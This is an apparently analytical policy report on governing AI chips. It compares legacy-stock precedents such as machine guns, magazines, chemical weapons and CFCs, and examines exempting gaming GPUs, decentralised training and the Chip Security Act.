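The machine-gun case can also make registration look too easy. When Congress froze the stock of machine guns, the stock was small and owners had already been required to register their guns for 52 years. A government that regulates AI chips has to build the register first, for a stock that will reach about 50 million H100e by the start of 2027.

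### Large-capacity magazines: exempt without a register

In 1994 Congress banned most ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The ban lasted ten years and exempted every magazine made before 13 September 1994, without requiring owners to register them. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) reports an industry estimate that 25 million exempt magazines were available in the United States in 1995.

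The exempt stock then grew, because importers could bring in foreign magazines that they certified were made before the ban. They brought in 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999, and by the end of 2000 they had permission to import 47 million. Makers had to put serial numbers on magazines produced after the ban, but officials could rarely tell whether an imported magazine without one had really been made before it.

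The price of large magazines for handguns rose nearly 50% from 1993 to 1994 and another 56% in 1995. In 1998 it was still almost 80% above its 1993 level, although rifle magazines had by then returned to roughly their earlier price. Koper and colleagues doubt that higher prices deterred many buyers, because a magazine is cheap compared with the gun. Before the ban, a large magazine for the TEC-9 pistol cost about $16.50 and the pistol about $260.

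Roth and Koper had already found the early price rises in a 1997 evaluation, but they couldn't get enough data on crimes. The 2004 evaluation used police records from four places. In Baltimore, guns with large magazines made up 14.0% of the guns police recovered from violent crimes in 1993 and 13.7% in 2002 and 2003. In Milwaukee murder investigations, the share rose from 21% before the ban to more than 36% in 1997 and 1998. Anchorage's figures fluctuated without a clear trend. Koper and colleagues think the "immense stock" of exempt magazines likely explains why criminal use didn't fall.

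The same law banned certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features and exempted about 1.5 million that people already owned. These guns' share of crime guns still fell by between 17% and 72% in the six cities studied, so the exemption did not by itself make the ban fail. The exempt guns were much scarcer than the magazines and cost far more, so a price rise was more likely to make them unaffordable for criminals. But some buyers switched to almost identical legal models. Counting those models barely changes the fall in Miami, from 32% to 30%, but turns Milwaukee's 17% fall into a 2% rise.

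The magazine ban may have started to work just before it ended. IRE's *During federal gun ban, data show drop in high-capacity magazines* summarises a newspaper analysis of Virginia police records, in which the share of recovered guns with large magazines began to fall around 1998 and reached a low of 9% in 2004, the year the ban expired. An earlier article in The Washington Post put the low at 10% and the share in 2010 at 22%. Koper told the newspaper that the ban was perhaps "finally starting to make a dent". The data cover only one state, but the timing is consistent with a large exempt stock taking years to wear out or get lost.

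The experience with magazines suggests that a government exempting legacy chips would also need to decide whether more of them may enter the country, since each import would add to the exempt stock. It would also need a way to tell old chips from new ones. Chip makers' sales records and serial numbers make this much easier than it was for magazines, and nobody could pass off a model launched in 2028 as a legacy chip from 2026. Models that stay on sale after the rule starts would be harder to sort, but a government could avoid most of this difficulty by collecting the serial numbers of every chip shipped before that date.

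The comparison with magazines overstates the danger of scattered chips in one respect. Each magazine makes a gun more dangerous wherever it is, so 25 million magazines remain dangerous even when scattered, but scattered chips are hard to use together for a large training run. The comparison fits better for running or fine-tuning existing models, which takes far fewer chips.

### Australian guns: a compulsory buy-back

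After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's state and federal governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. They offered to buy the banned guns from owners at market value and raised the money through a temporary tax. Anyone who kept a banned gun after the deadline risked prison.

Owners handed in 643,726 guns in 1996 and 1997. Estimates of the share of banned guns this represented range from 40% to 80%, because several states had never registered rifles and shotguns and nobody knew how many there had been. Owners kept about 160,000 banned guns if the share was 80%, or about 970,000 if it was 40%. A twofold range in the estimated share therefore produces a sixfold range in the number of guns left over, which is a problem for any policy that depends on how many ungoverned items remain.

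Snopes quotes the economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill, who calculate that the buy-back reduced Australia's total stock of guns by about a fifth and nearly halved the number of households with a gun. Australians have since imported many guns of permitted types, and critics say that these brought the total back to its old level within 20 years. The buy-back's success depends on how many guns of the banned types remain, so these imports don't count against it, just as sales of governed chips wouldn't count against hardware governance.

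Researchers disagree about how much the buy-back reduced violence. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) found that firearm homicides didn't fall in the first years and that the firearm share of robberies had been declining since 1993. They think a country with strict gun laws and little gun crime couldn't have expected a large effect on total violent crime. Leigh and Neill used data from a full decade and found a significant fall in firearm deaths. Australia had 14 mass shootings in the 15 years before the reform and no public ones in the 20 years after it. The contrast is striking, but such events are rare and the governments also tightened the rules on who could own a gun, so it is hard to attribute to the buy-back alone.

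Australia was unusually well suited to a gun buy-back because it has no land borders and didn't make the banned guns, so few new ones arrived to replace those the governments destroyed. A worldwide buy-back of AI chips would have a similar advantage if every chip-making country took part. A national buy-back would lack that advantage because owners could sell their chips abroad to anyone who offered more than the government.

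A bigger difference is how much owners would lose. Many Australian owners gave up a rifle they seldom used, worth a few hundred dollars, while the owner of a working H100 would lose a steady income as well as the machine. Paying market value was enough to make the Australian scheme acceptable to most owners, but it would probably be too little for owners of AI chips until the chips neared the end of their commercial lives.

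### Chemical weapons: declare and destroy

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. Each member must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and destroy them while inspectors watch. The first members originally had until April 2007 to finish destroying their weapons, and they could ask for up to five more years.

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. By July 2023 they had destroyed all of it, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Both had still intended to disarm, but burning or neutralising nerve agents safely requires special plants, and people who lived near the American sites fought some of the plans for years.

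Incomplete declarations were a more serious weakness than delays. Albania joined in 1994 but declared its 16 tonnes only in 2003, after finding them in a communist-era bunker. Libya declared a stock in 2004 but withheld some filled shells, which came to light when a new government took over in 2011.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which foreign ships carried away for destruction the following year. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and the government amended it repeatedly. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the government responsible.

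Syria's declared stock of chemical weapons was less than 2% of the world total, and whatever it kept back or made later was smaller still. The Chemical Weapons Convention eliminated an enormous quantity of weapons but left one government with enough to kill a town's residents. A treaty limiting AI training could fail in the same way, because a state that hid 1% of the world's chips would have enough for a very large training run.

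Chips are easier to dispose of in practice than chemical weapons. A shredder can destroy a chip in seconds, without a dedicated plant or special permit. Governments are also unlikely to forget a warehouse of chips that cost $25,000 each and are only a few years old. But speed matters more with chips. It made little difference to anyone's safety whether a guarded American chemical weapons depot closed in 2012 or 2023, whereas a large cluster of chips left running could finish a dangerous training run within months.

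The Chemical Weapons Convention is weakest as evidence that governments would be willing to give up AI chips. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect, because the weapons were old, dangerous to store and of doubtful military value. Other governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. Chip owners, by contrast, want to keep their property, and the largest states regard the chips as essential to their economic and military strength.

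### CFCs and halons: stop production, leave the equipment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by ending the production of chemicals that damage it. These include CFCs, which were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and halons, which were common in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to stop making halons by the start of 1994 and CFCs by the start of 1996, with narrow exceptions. Developing countries had until 2010. Owners could keep using their existing equipment.

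Specialists call the gas inside old equipment a bank. It escapes slowly, when a refrigerator leaks or someone demolishes a building with CFC foam in its walls. In 2020, researchers led by Megan Lickley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the remaining CFC banks, if nobody collected the gas, could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. They would also cause as much warming as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. These are large harms, but the treaty still worked, since the ozone layer is recovering.

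The bank of existing halon let governments end production without grounding aircraft. Airlines and armed forces had no good substitute for halon in some fire-fighting systems, so they bought it from people who no longer needed it and reused it. Legacy chips could similarly serve users whose work a new mechanism would disrupt, such as hospitals with certified equipment, as long as the chips stayed on a register.

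Old equipment also made it easier to hide violations. In the 1990s, smugglers brought newly made CFCs into the United States labelled as recycled gas, which was legal to import. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain a rise, so someone was probably making the gas again. The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

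An unregistered stock of legacy chips would offer the same kind of cover, because the owner of a newly smuggled chip could say it was an old one. But enforcement would be harder for chips than the Montreal case suggests. Escaped CFCs mix in the atmosphere, so a few measuring stations can detect a change in the worldwide total without anyone's permission. Computation leaves no such trace, so inspectors have no instrument that measures the world's total AI training.

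A bank of CFCs also empties on its own as the gas leaks out. Each kilogram does its damage once, when it escapes, while a legacy chip can be used in repeated training runs until it breaks.

### Fissile material: deadlock over old stocks

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials used in nuclear weapons. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to stop their production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed in 1995 to negotiate one, but couldn't agree on whether it should also cover existing stocks, so the mandate left that question open. The conference takes decisions by consensus, and thirty years later it had not produced a treaty.

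Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent. It has less fissile material than India and argues that a ban on new production alone would make its disadvantage permanent. States with large stocks have generally preferred a treaty that applies only to future production, which would require little change from them because several have already stopped producing.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Losing track of 1% of the uranium would mean losing enough for up to 500 bombs, and the uranium estimate is uncertain by several percent.

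One attempt to reduce an existing stock did succeed. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, which Russia diluted into fuel for American power stations. Russia needed the money and had far more uranium than it wanted. The United States got a useful product in return, but a government that bought chips to destroy them would not.

The dispute over who has the larger stock is the most relevant of these precedents for a treaty on AI chips. The United States has far more AI computing power than China. If a treaty stopped or capped new production but left existing chips alone, China would view it much as Pakistan views the production ban.

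A rule requiring mechanisms only on new chips would cause less trouble on this point. Plutonium made in 1960 still works in a bomb, whereas old chips provide a shrinking share of the world's computing power as long as sales keep growing. The advantage in old chips would soon matter less than the advantage in making new ones. China could still object to the rule on that ground.

### What decided the outcomes

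| Stock | Who owned it | Records before the rule | Payment to owners | Did old items become outdated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine guns | Private owners of about 176,000 guns | Register since 1934 | None, but resale prices soared | Hardly |
| Large-capacity magazines | Millions of people | None | None | No |
| Banned Australian guns | Hundreds of thousands of people | Incomplete | Market value | Hardly |
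| Chemical weapons | Eight governments | Secret state records | None, but some foreign aid | Partly |
| CFCs and halons | Households and companies everywhere | Production totals, few locations | Mostly none | Yes, as substitutes arrived |
| Fissile material | A small number of governments | Mostly secret | US purchase of 500 tonnes | No |
| AI chips | Five companies hold 71%, many others the rest | Makers' and sellers' records | Undecided | Yes, within a few years at the frontier |

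Congress let private owners keep both the machine guns and the magazines, but only the machine guns were on a register. Good records helped with the machine guns partly because there were so few of them. There were about 140 times as many magazines, and each was far cheaper than a machine gun. A register of 25 million unmarked magazines would have been expensive to run, and many owners would have ignored it.

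AI chips are expensive, like the machine guns, and numerous, like the magazines. A register is more realistic for chips because five companies hold most of the computing power. The experience with magazines therefore applies mainly to the 29% that everyone else owns, and those chips are also the most likely to be resold.

Having few owners makes a stock easier to control only if those owners cooperate. Eight governments declared chemical weapons, and at least two of them hid some. Most governments would find chips harder to hide than chemical weapons, because foreign suppliers keep records of the chips, whereas Syria could run much of its weapons programme within its own borders.

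Paying owners to give up their stocks worked in Australia and Russia because the sellers had limited use for them. Chip owners will be in that position once newer chips make their old ones unprofitable to run. A government that waits until then will get the old chips cheaply, but if it wants to enforce a fixed cap on training, they will have been a danger for years before it buys them.

AI chips become obsolete faster than guns or plutonium. Buyers still pay tens of thousands of dollars for an M16 from the 1980s because it does nearly everything a new one does. A ten-year-old AI chip is of little use for frontier AI, so the gun and plutonium cases are too pessimistic a guide to rules that apply only to the most powerful models of the day.

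The same cases are too optimistic a guide to a fixed limit on what anyone may train. A magazine from 1993 still holds the same number of rounds, but better algorithms let the owner of an old chip train a more capable model each year with the same number of operations.

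## Whether to cover consumer and gaming GPUs

Gaming cards resemble the exempt magazines more than any other AI chips do, because they have millions of private owners and no government keeps a list of them. Most proposals would leave them ungoverned, which is safe only if they are of little use for the work a regime wants to control.

### What a gaming card can do

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* suggests that it will have no successor before 2027. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the B300 data-centre chip.

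| | RTX 5090 | B300 | B300's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 0.84 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 6 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4.5 |
| Link to other chips, each way | 0.064 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 14 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 1,400 W | 2.4 |
| Price | $5,000–$9,500 | $43,000 | 4.5–8.6 |

Both RTX 5090 prices come from September 2026 articles in Tom's Hardware. The lower one is from *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The higher one, which some resellers were asking, is from *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

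Gaming cards used to be much better value than data-centre GPUs. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which predates the RTX 5090, found that high-end cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The RTX 5090 was in that range at its launch price of about $2,000. At $5,000 it offers only 1.4 times as many peak operations per dollar as a B300, and at $9,500 it offers fewer. Prices may still be rising. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months.

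The RTX 5090 does best on work that fits on one card. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it produces, so memory bandwidth usually sets the speed. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at one byte each, which an RTX 5090 can read about 128 times a second and a B300 about 570 times. For a single user, the gaming card gives at least as much speed per dollar.

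Training a large model is much harder on gaming cards. It takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store the latest correction to each parameter and a running record of earlier ones, as well as the parameter itself. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, needs about 10.7 terabytes. Holding that much takes 38 B300s, which fit in one rack where very fast links join up to 72 chips. It would take 336 RTX 5090s, which would fill 42 eight-card servers and spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

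Nvidia also halves the gaming card's speed when it adds up results at 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. An RTX 5090 therefore counts as 0.42 H100e by peak 8-bit speed but performs like only about 0.21 H100s in training. If gaming cards reached the 40% utilisation assumed for H100s, which is a generous assumption, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would take 138,000 RTX 5090s. They would cost about $690 million at the lower price, nearly as much as the 29,000 H100s that could do the same job, and would draw 79 megawatts, compared with 20 for the H100s. The main reason to choose gaming cards for a secret training run would be that the rules exempt them.

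### The case for exempting them

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt gaming cards if they made some effort to limit the cards' usefulness in large systems and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or major company used the cards on a large scale. Purchases would be more obvious the more of the supply one buyer took. With the RTX 5090 already unavailable from American online shops, an order for 138,000 of them would be very conspicuous.

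Large companies also have legal and practical reasons to avoid these cards. Nvidia's driver licence prohibits using them in data centres, and IAPS also cites problems with the driver software and the cards' shape, and a lack of technical support. IAPS thinks substantial engineering work could overcome the practical problems. The licence would deter a company like Microsoft but not a secret government project, so for states the argument depends mainly on detection.

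Aarne and Petrie also argue that if even a few cards proved dangerous, restricting new ones would do little to hamper a malicious group, because governments couldn't realistically recall the cards already in people's homes. The world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies anyway. They think the small benefit would not justify the administrative cost and the harm to trade.

This argument is strongest in the first years of a rule. Old cards would remain available, but newer ones would be faster, so a rule that covered the newer cards would gradually matter more. The same is true of data-centre chips. In the meantime, a government can register a hyperscaler's old chips, but a register of gaming computers would be expensive, intrusive and full of gaps.

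### The case against

The number of cards is the most obvious worry. IAPS simulated efforts by Chinese buyers to stockpile gaming cards up to 2035 and found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions. Better policy and enforcement might cut that to about a third. Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile that would matter, but by that they mean one that would let China keep pace with the frontier. IAPS also thinks gaming cards could not do that, and expected the stockpile to provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own chips.

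A million RTX 5090s would add 420,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. That is still a lot for a worldwide training cap, because if one owner could bring them all together and keep them running, they could do seven 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

Owners can also make the cards more useful for AI. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them to fit in servers, and that resellers stockpile them. Sellers have offered previous-generation RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 24. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 36 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on one of these modified cards but not on an unmodified RTX 5090.

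A few cards are enough to run or adapt models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so 11 RTX 5090s, costing $55,000 in total, could hold it. Fine-tuning needs little more memory than that if the owner freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

The main reason to worry about gaming cards is that people could use them to misuse published models. This is only a weak argument for putting governance mechanisms in the cards, because a mechanism would have to detect harmful use of a model on a single card that its owner fully controls. Aarne and Petrie think most of the plausible mechanisms for preventing malicious use are poorly suited to consumer chips.

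### Training over the internet

Gaming cards would matter much more if thousands of owners could train a large model together from home. In ordinary training on several groups of chips, each group has a copy of the model and processes its own batch of text. After every batch, the groups average their changes to the parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. Training would require 235,000 exchanges and take about 5,000 years.

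In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges much rarer. Each participant trains its own copy for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change. The participants average their changes, update the common model and start again from there. This cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

The efficiency loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

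Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who exchanged results every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. They kept what they hadn't sent and added it to the next update. Each upload shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which a home connection could send in under five minutes.

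But each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are Blackwell data-centre chips rather than gaming cards, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20. DiLoCo normally requires each participant to hold the whole model, and training one of this size takes over a terabyte of memory, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090 gaming cards. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests designed for participants with a single GPU and a home internet connection, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

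Splitting the model between participants gets around the memory limit, but the cards then have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout each step. This is less of a problem for larger models, because computation grows faster than communication as model size increases. The company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on a volunteer network.

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model anyone has finished training over the internet. For some runs, the table uses a standard approximation of training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens. It converts all runs into H100s at 40% utilisation.

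| Model | How its developers trained it | Run size (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 18 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 85 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 140 |
| Grok 4 | In data centres | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | In data centres | 10^27 | 293,000 |

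Covenant-72B was trained with about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. It roughly matched Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B on the tests Lidin and colleagues report. Even an academic project can now use more compute than Covenant-72B did, at a single site. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes a Stanford-led training run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times Covenant-72B's compute, planned to take about three months on 11 racks of Nvidia chips.

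Some tests have used bigger models, but they were tests of the methods and did not produce finished models. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, advertises a training system tested at 107 billion parameters, and Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. Covenant AI has since left the network on which it trained its model. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, the project that replaced it is aiming for a trillion parameters. The model that project has published, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion.

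### How far it could scale

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth seems to have slowed since Epoch published that analysis in December 2025. The largest internet runs had used at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP by then, so another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

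Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable and that gathering enough chips is harder. It compares AI training with two other kinds of shared computing. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

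Bitcoin is a doubtful guide to how much computing people would contribute to a shared AI model, because its network automatically pays miners in a currency they can sell, and a shared model has no equally reliable source of income. Folding@home is a more realistic comparison for volunteers with gaming cards. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be far behind the frontier but 20 times the draft treaty's worldwide limit. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but that it limits the effectiveness of rules that assume training happens in large data centres.

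For now, these methods are more useful for connecting scattered data-centre chips than gaming cards. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates training a model with 5 billion parameters across two data centres, with one second of computation per step. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required 183 gigabits per second of bandwidth with ordinary training and 3 with the new method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters, trained this way across four American regions, matched the quality of single-site training. An evader could use the method to combine legacy data-centre chips from several sites, whether or not gaming cards were exempt.

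### What export thresholds did to the RTX 4090 and its successors

When a threshold reaches gaming cards, chip makers can respond by designing slower ones, as Nvidia did under the American export rules in force since October 2023. The rules multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800, which equals 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* explains that the RTX 4090 exceeded it by about 10%, so Nvidia designed the slightly slower RTX 4090D for China.

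Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had just warned companies against this. In a speech reported in PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*, she said that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia sold the RTX 4090D anyway. For the next generation, it made an RTX 5090D with almost the same hardware as the RTX 5090 but lower AI performance.

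In 2025 American officials began to worry about memory bandwidth, which the threshold did not cover. 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China* (2025) linked this concern to reports that Nvidia had stopped delivering the RTX 5090D. Nvidia then released a version with 25% less memory and bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists it at $2,299, the same price as the original. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price* (Pabia, 2025) cites a review that found almost no difference between the two cards in games.

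The threshold therefore had some of the intended effect. Nvidia reduced the features that matter most for AI, and Chinese gamers lost very little. But each version stayed close to the limit, and some of the reductions may be reversible. Workshops that already enlarge gaming cards' memory could try to do the same with these cards, although a narrower memory connection is harder to undo. Software limits have a poor record too. In 2021 Nvidia slowed its new gaming cards when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed.

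*Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Chinese customs stopped admitting the reduced card in May 2026 without explanation. The United States had recently authorised sales to China of the H200, a much more capable data-centre chip. Limiting gaming cards does little for export control if buyers can get better chips legally.

### Choosing a rule

Fully exempting consumer and gaming GPUs is good enough for rules on known developers, because auditors would already be checking the data centres where those companies train their models and would notice racks of gaming cards.

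Export controls need a performance threshold or some other way of separating consumer GPUs from data-centre chips. The current rules require a licence for high-end gaming cards but allow exceptions, because Nvidia doesn't design or market them for data centres. IAPS would keep this distinction for now, since chip designers can work around technical definitions, but would refuse exceptions for blacklisted buyers and for future cards that are well suited to large AI workloads. A fixed threshold would soon affect ordinary gamers too. The RTX 5080, the model below the RTX 5090, scores about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach the threshold of 4,800.

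Limits on fast links between chips target large clusters and barely affect gamers. Nvidia has already removed its fast chip-to-chip connection from gaming cards, beginning with the RTX 4090's generation in 2022. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on cards that have fast networking or can run any software, which would encourage makers to sell more restricted products, like games consoles. DiLoCo, a training method that needs less communication between chips, makes limits on links less effective, but only for participants with enough memory to hold the model.

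Reporting bulk sales is more useful for a worldwide cap. Suppose sellers had to report anyone who bought more than 100 top cards. A 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days would take 13,800 RTX 5090s, so an evader would need at least 138 front buyers to avoid being reported. Aarne and Petrie also suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If officials checked 1% of buyers and could recognise a front buyer, they would have a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 138. Second-hand sales would be missed unless resellers had to report them too.

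The draft treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters would complement sales reports, because it would apply to the clusters people assemble rather than to their purchases. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would allow up to 40 RTX 5090s in one place. That would not affect gamers or most small businesses, but it is enough memory to hold several copies of DeepSeek-V3.

Putting a mechanism in only the top models would be the most intrusive option. A cap on the number of cards that can work together would suit gaming cards better than a location check or a renewable licence, since a gamer uses one card and may be offline. If the next generation is due in 2027, it is probably too far along in development to add new security hardware, and a firmware cap might last no longer than the cap on mining did. Unless gaming cards become much better at working together, reporting bulk sales would provide most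 of the benefit at far lower cost.

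## Writing a rule that binds every chip maker

Exempting gaming cards makes sense only if the rule covers every maker's data-centre chips. Lawmakers have to decide which chips to include, what triggers the duty and who has to comply. The most detailed attempt so far is the Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass before the end of 2026. It is meant to keep American chips out of China, so it doesn't aim for the coverage a worldwide training cap would need.

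### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In late June, Huizenga filed a new version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

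The Act was not yet law in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill along with two other chip measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. The final text was still pending on 4 December, so details of the June version may change.

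That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers the advanced AI chips on the American export-control list, computers that contain them, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. It names no maker, so the same criteria apply to a TPU and an Nvidia chip.

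The duty begins when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. No sale is necessary, so Google is exporting TPUs if it ships them from the United States to its own data centre in Finland.

There are several ways to comply:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements by an American company, or another one the Commerce Department trusts, that it still has all its chips and controls them securely
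- ping-based location checks
- anything else that convinces the Commerce Department that nobody has diverted the chip

The Commerce Department would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand pings from a small cloud company in Malaysia but accept signed statements from Microsoft. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give owners time to prepare.

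Early drafts were vaguer. One published by the House China Select Committee defined a chip security mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical one. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website added audits and company certifications as examples. These additions made compliance easier, but every exporter could then obey the law without putting a mechanism in any chip. The number of compliant chips could therefore be much larger than the number of governed chips.

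The deadlines have slipped too. The table combines Rehman's comparison with the June text.

| Step | May 2025 version | June 2026 version | Latest date if signed on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | 180 days | One year | End of 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year, reporting optional | End of 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | End of 2028 |
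| Stronger mechanisms required | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | End of 2030 |

Some of the weakening happened between March and June. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required mechanisms that can verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with recommendations the Commerce Department itself would make within 210 days. Reporting failed checks was compulsory in the March text, but under the June text it is only something the final rule "may include".

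The June version also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The first mechanisms must use techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which in practice means software like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, or people counting chips. Operating licences and secure usage meters would have to come from another law.

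### What an export rule leaves out

The June version of the Act exempts all chips in the United States, where about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone. About 10% has gone to China, so the Act would have most of its effect in the remaining countries, which have received about 18%.

If future sales follow the same pattern, the Act will never cover much more than 18% of the world's computing power. With c = 0.18 in the turnover formula and growth of 2.5 times a year, coverage after three years is 17%.

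The gap matters less for export controls than for a training cap, but chips in the United States may not stay there. A smuggler could buy chips from an American owner who never had to put a mechanism on them, then ship them abroad. The Act would make the shipment illegal, as it already is if the chips are going to China, but nothing in the chips would reveal where they went.

Resale abroad would bring some older chips under the rule, because the June version has no exemption for chips made before it takes effect. American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use. If a Malaysian cloud company sold its 2023 H100s to another Malaysian company, the sale would be an in-country transfer, and if the buyer was in Thailand, it would be a re-export. Either way, the chips would need a mechanism. An A100 that can't run a location check could still comply through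 audits.

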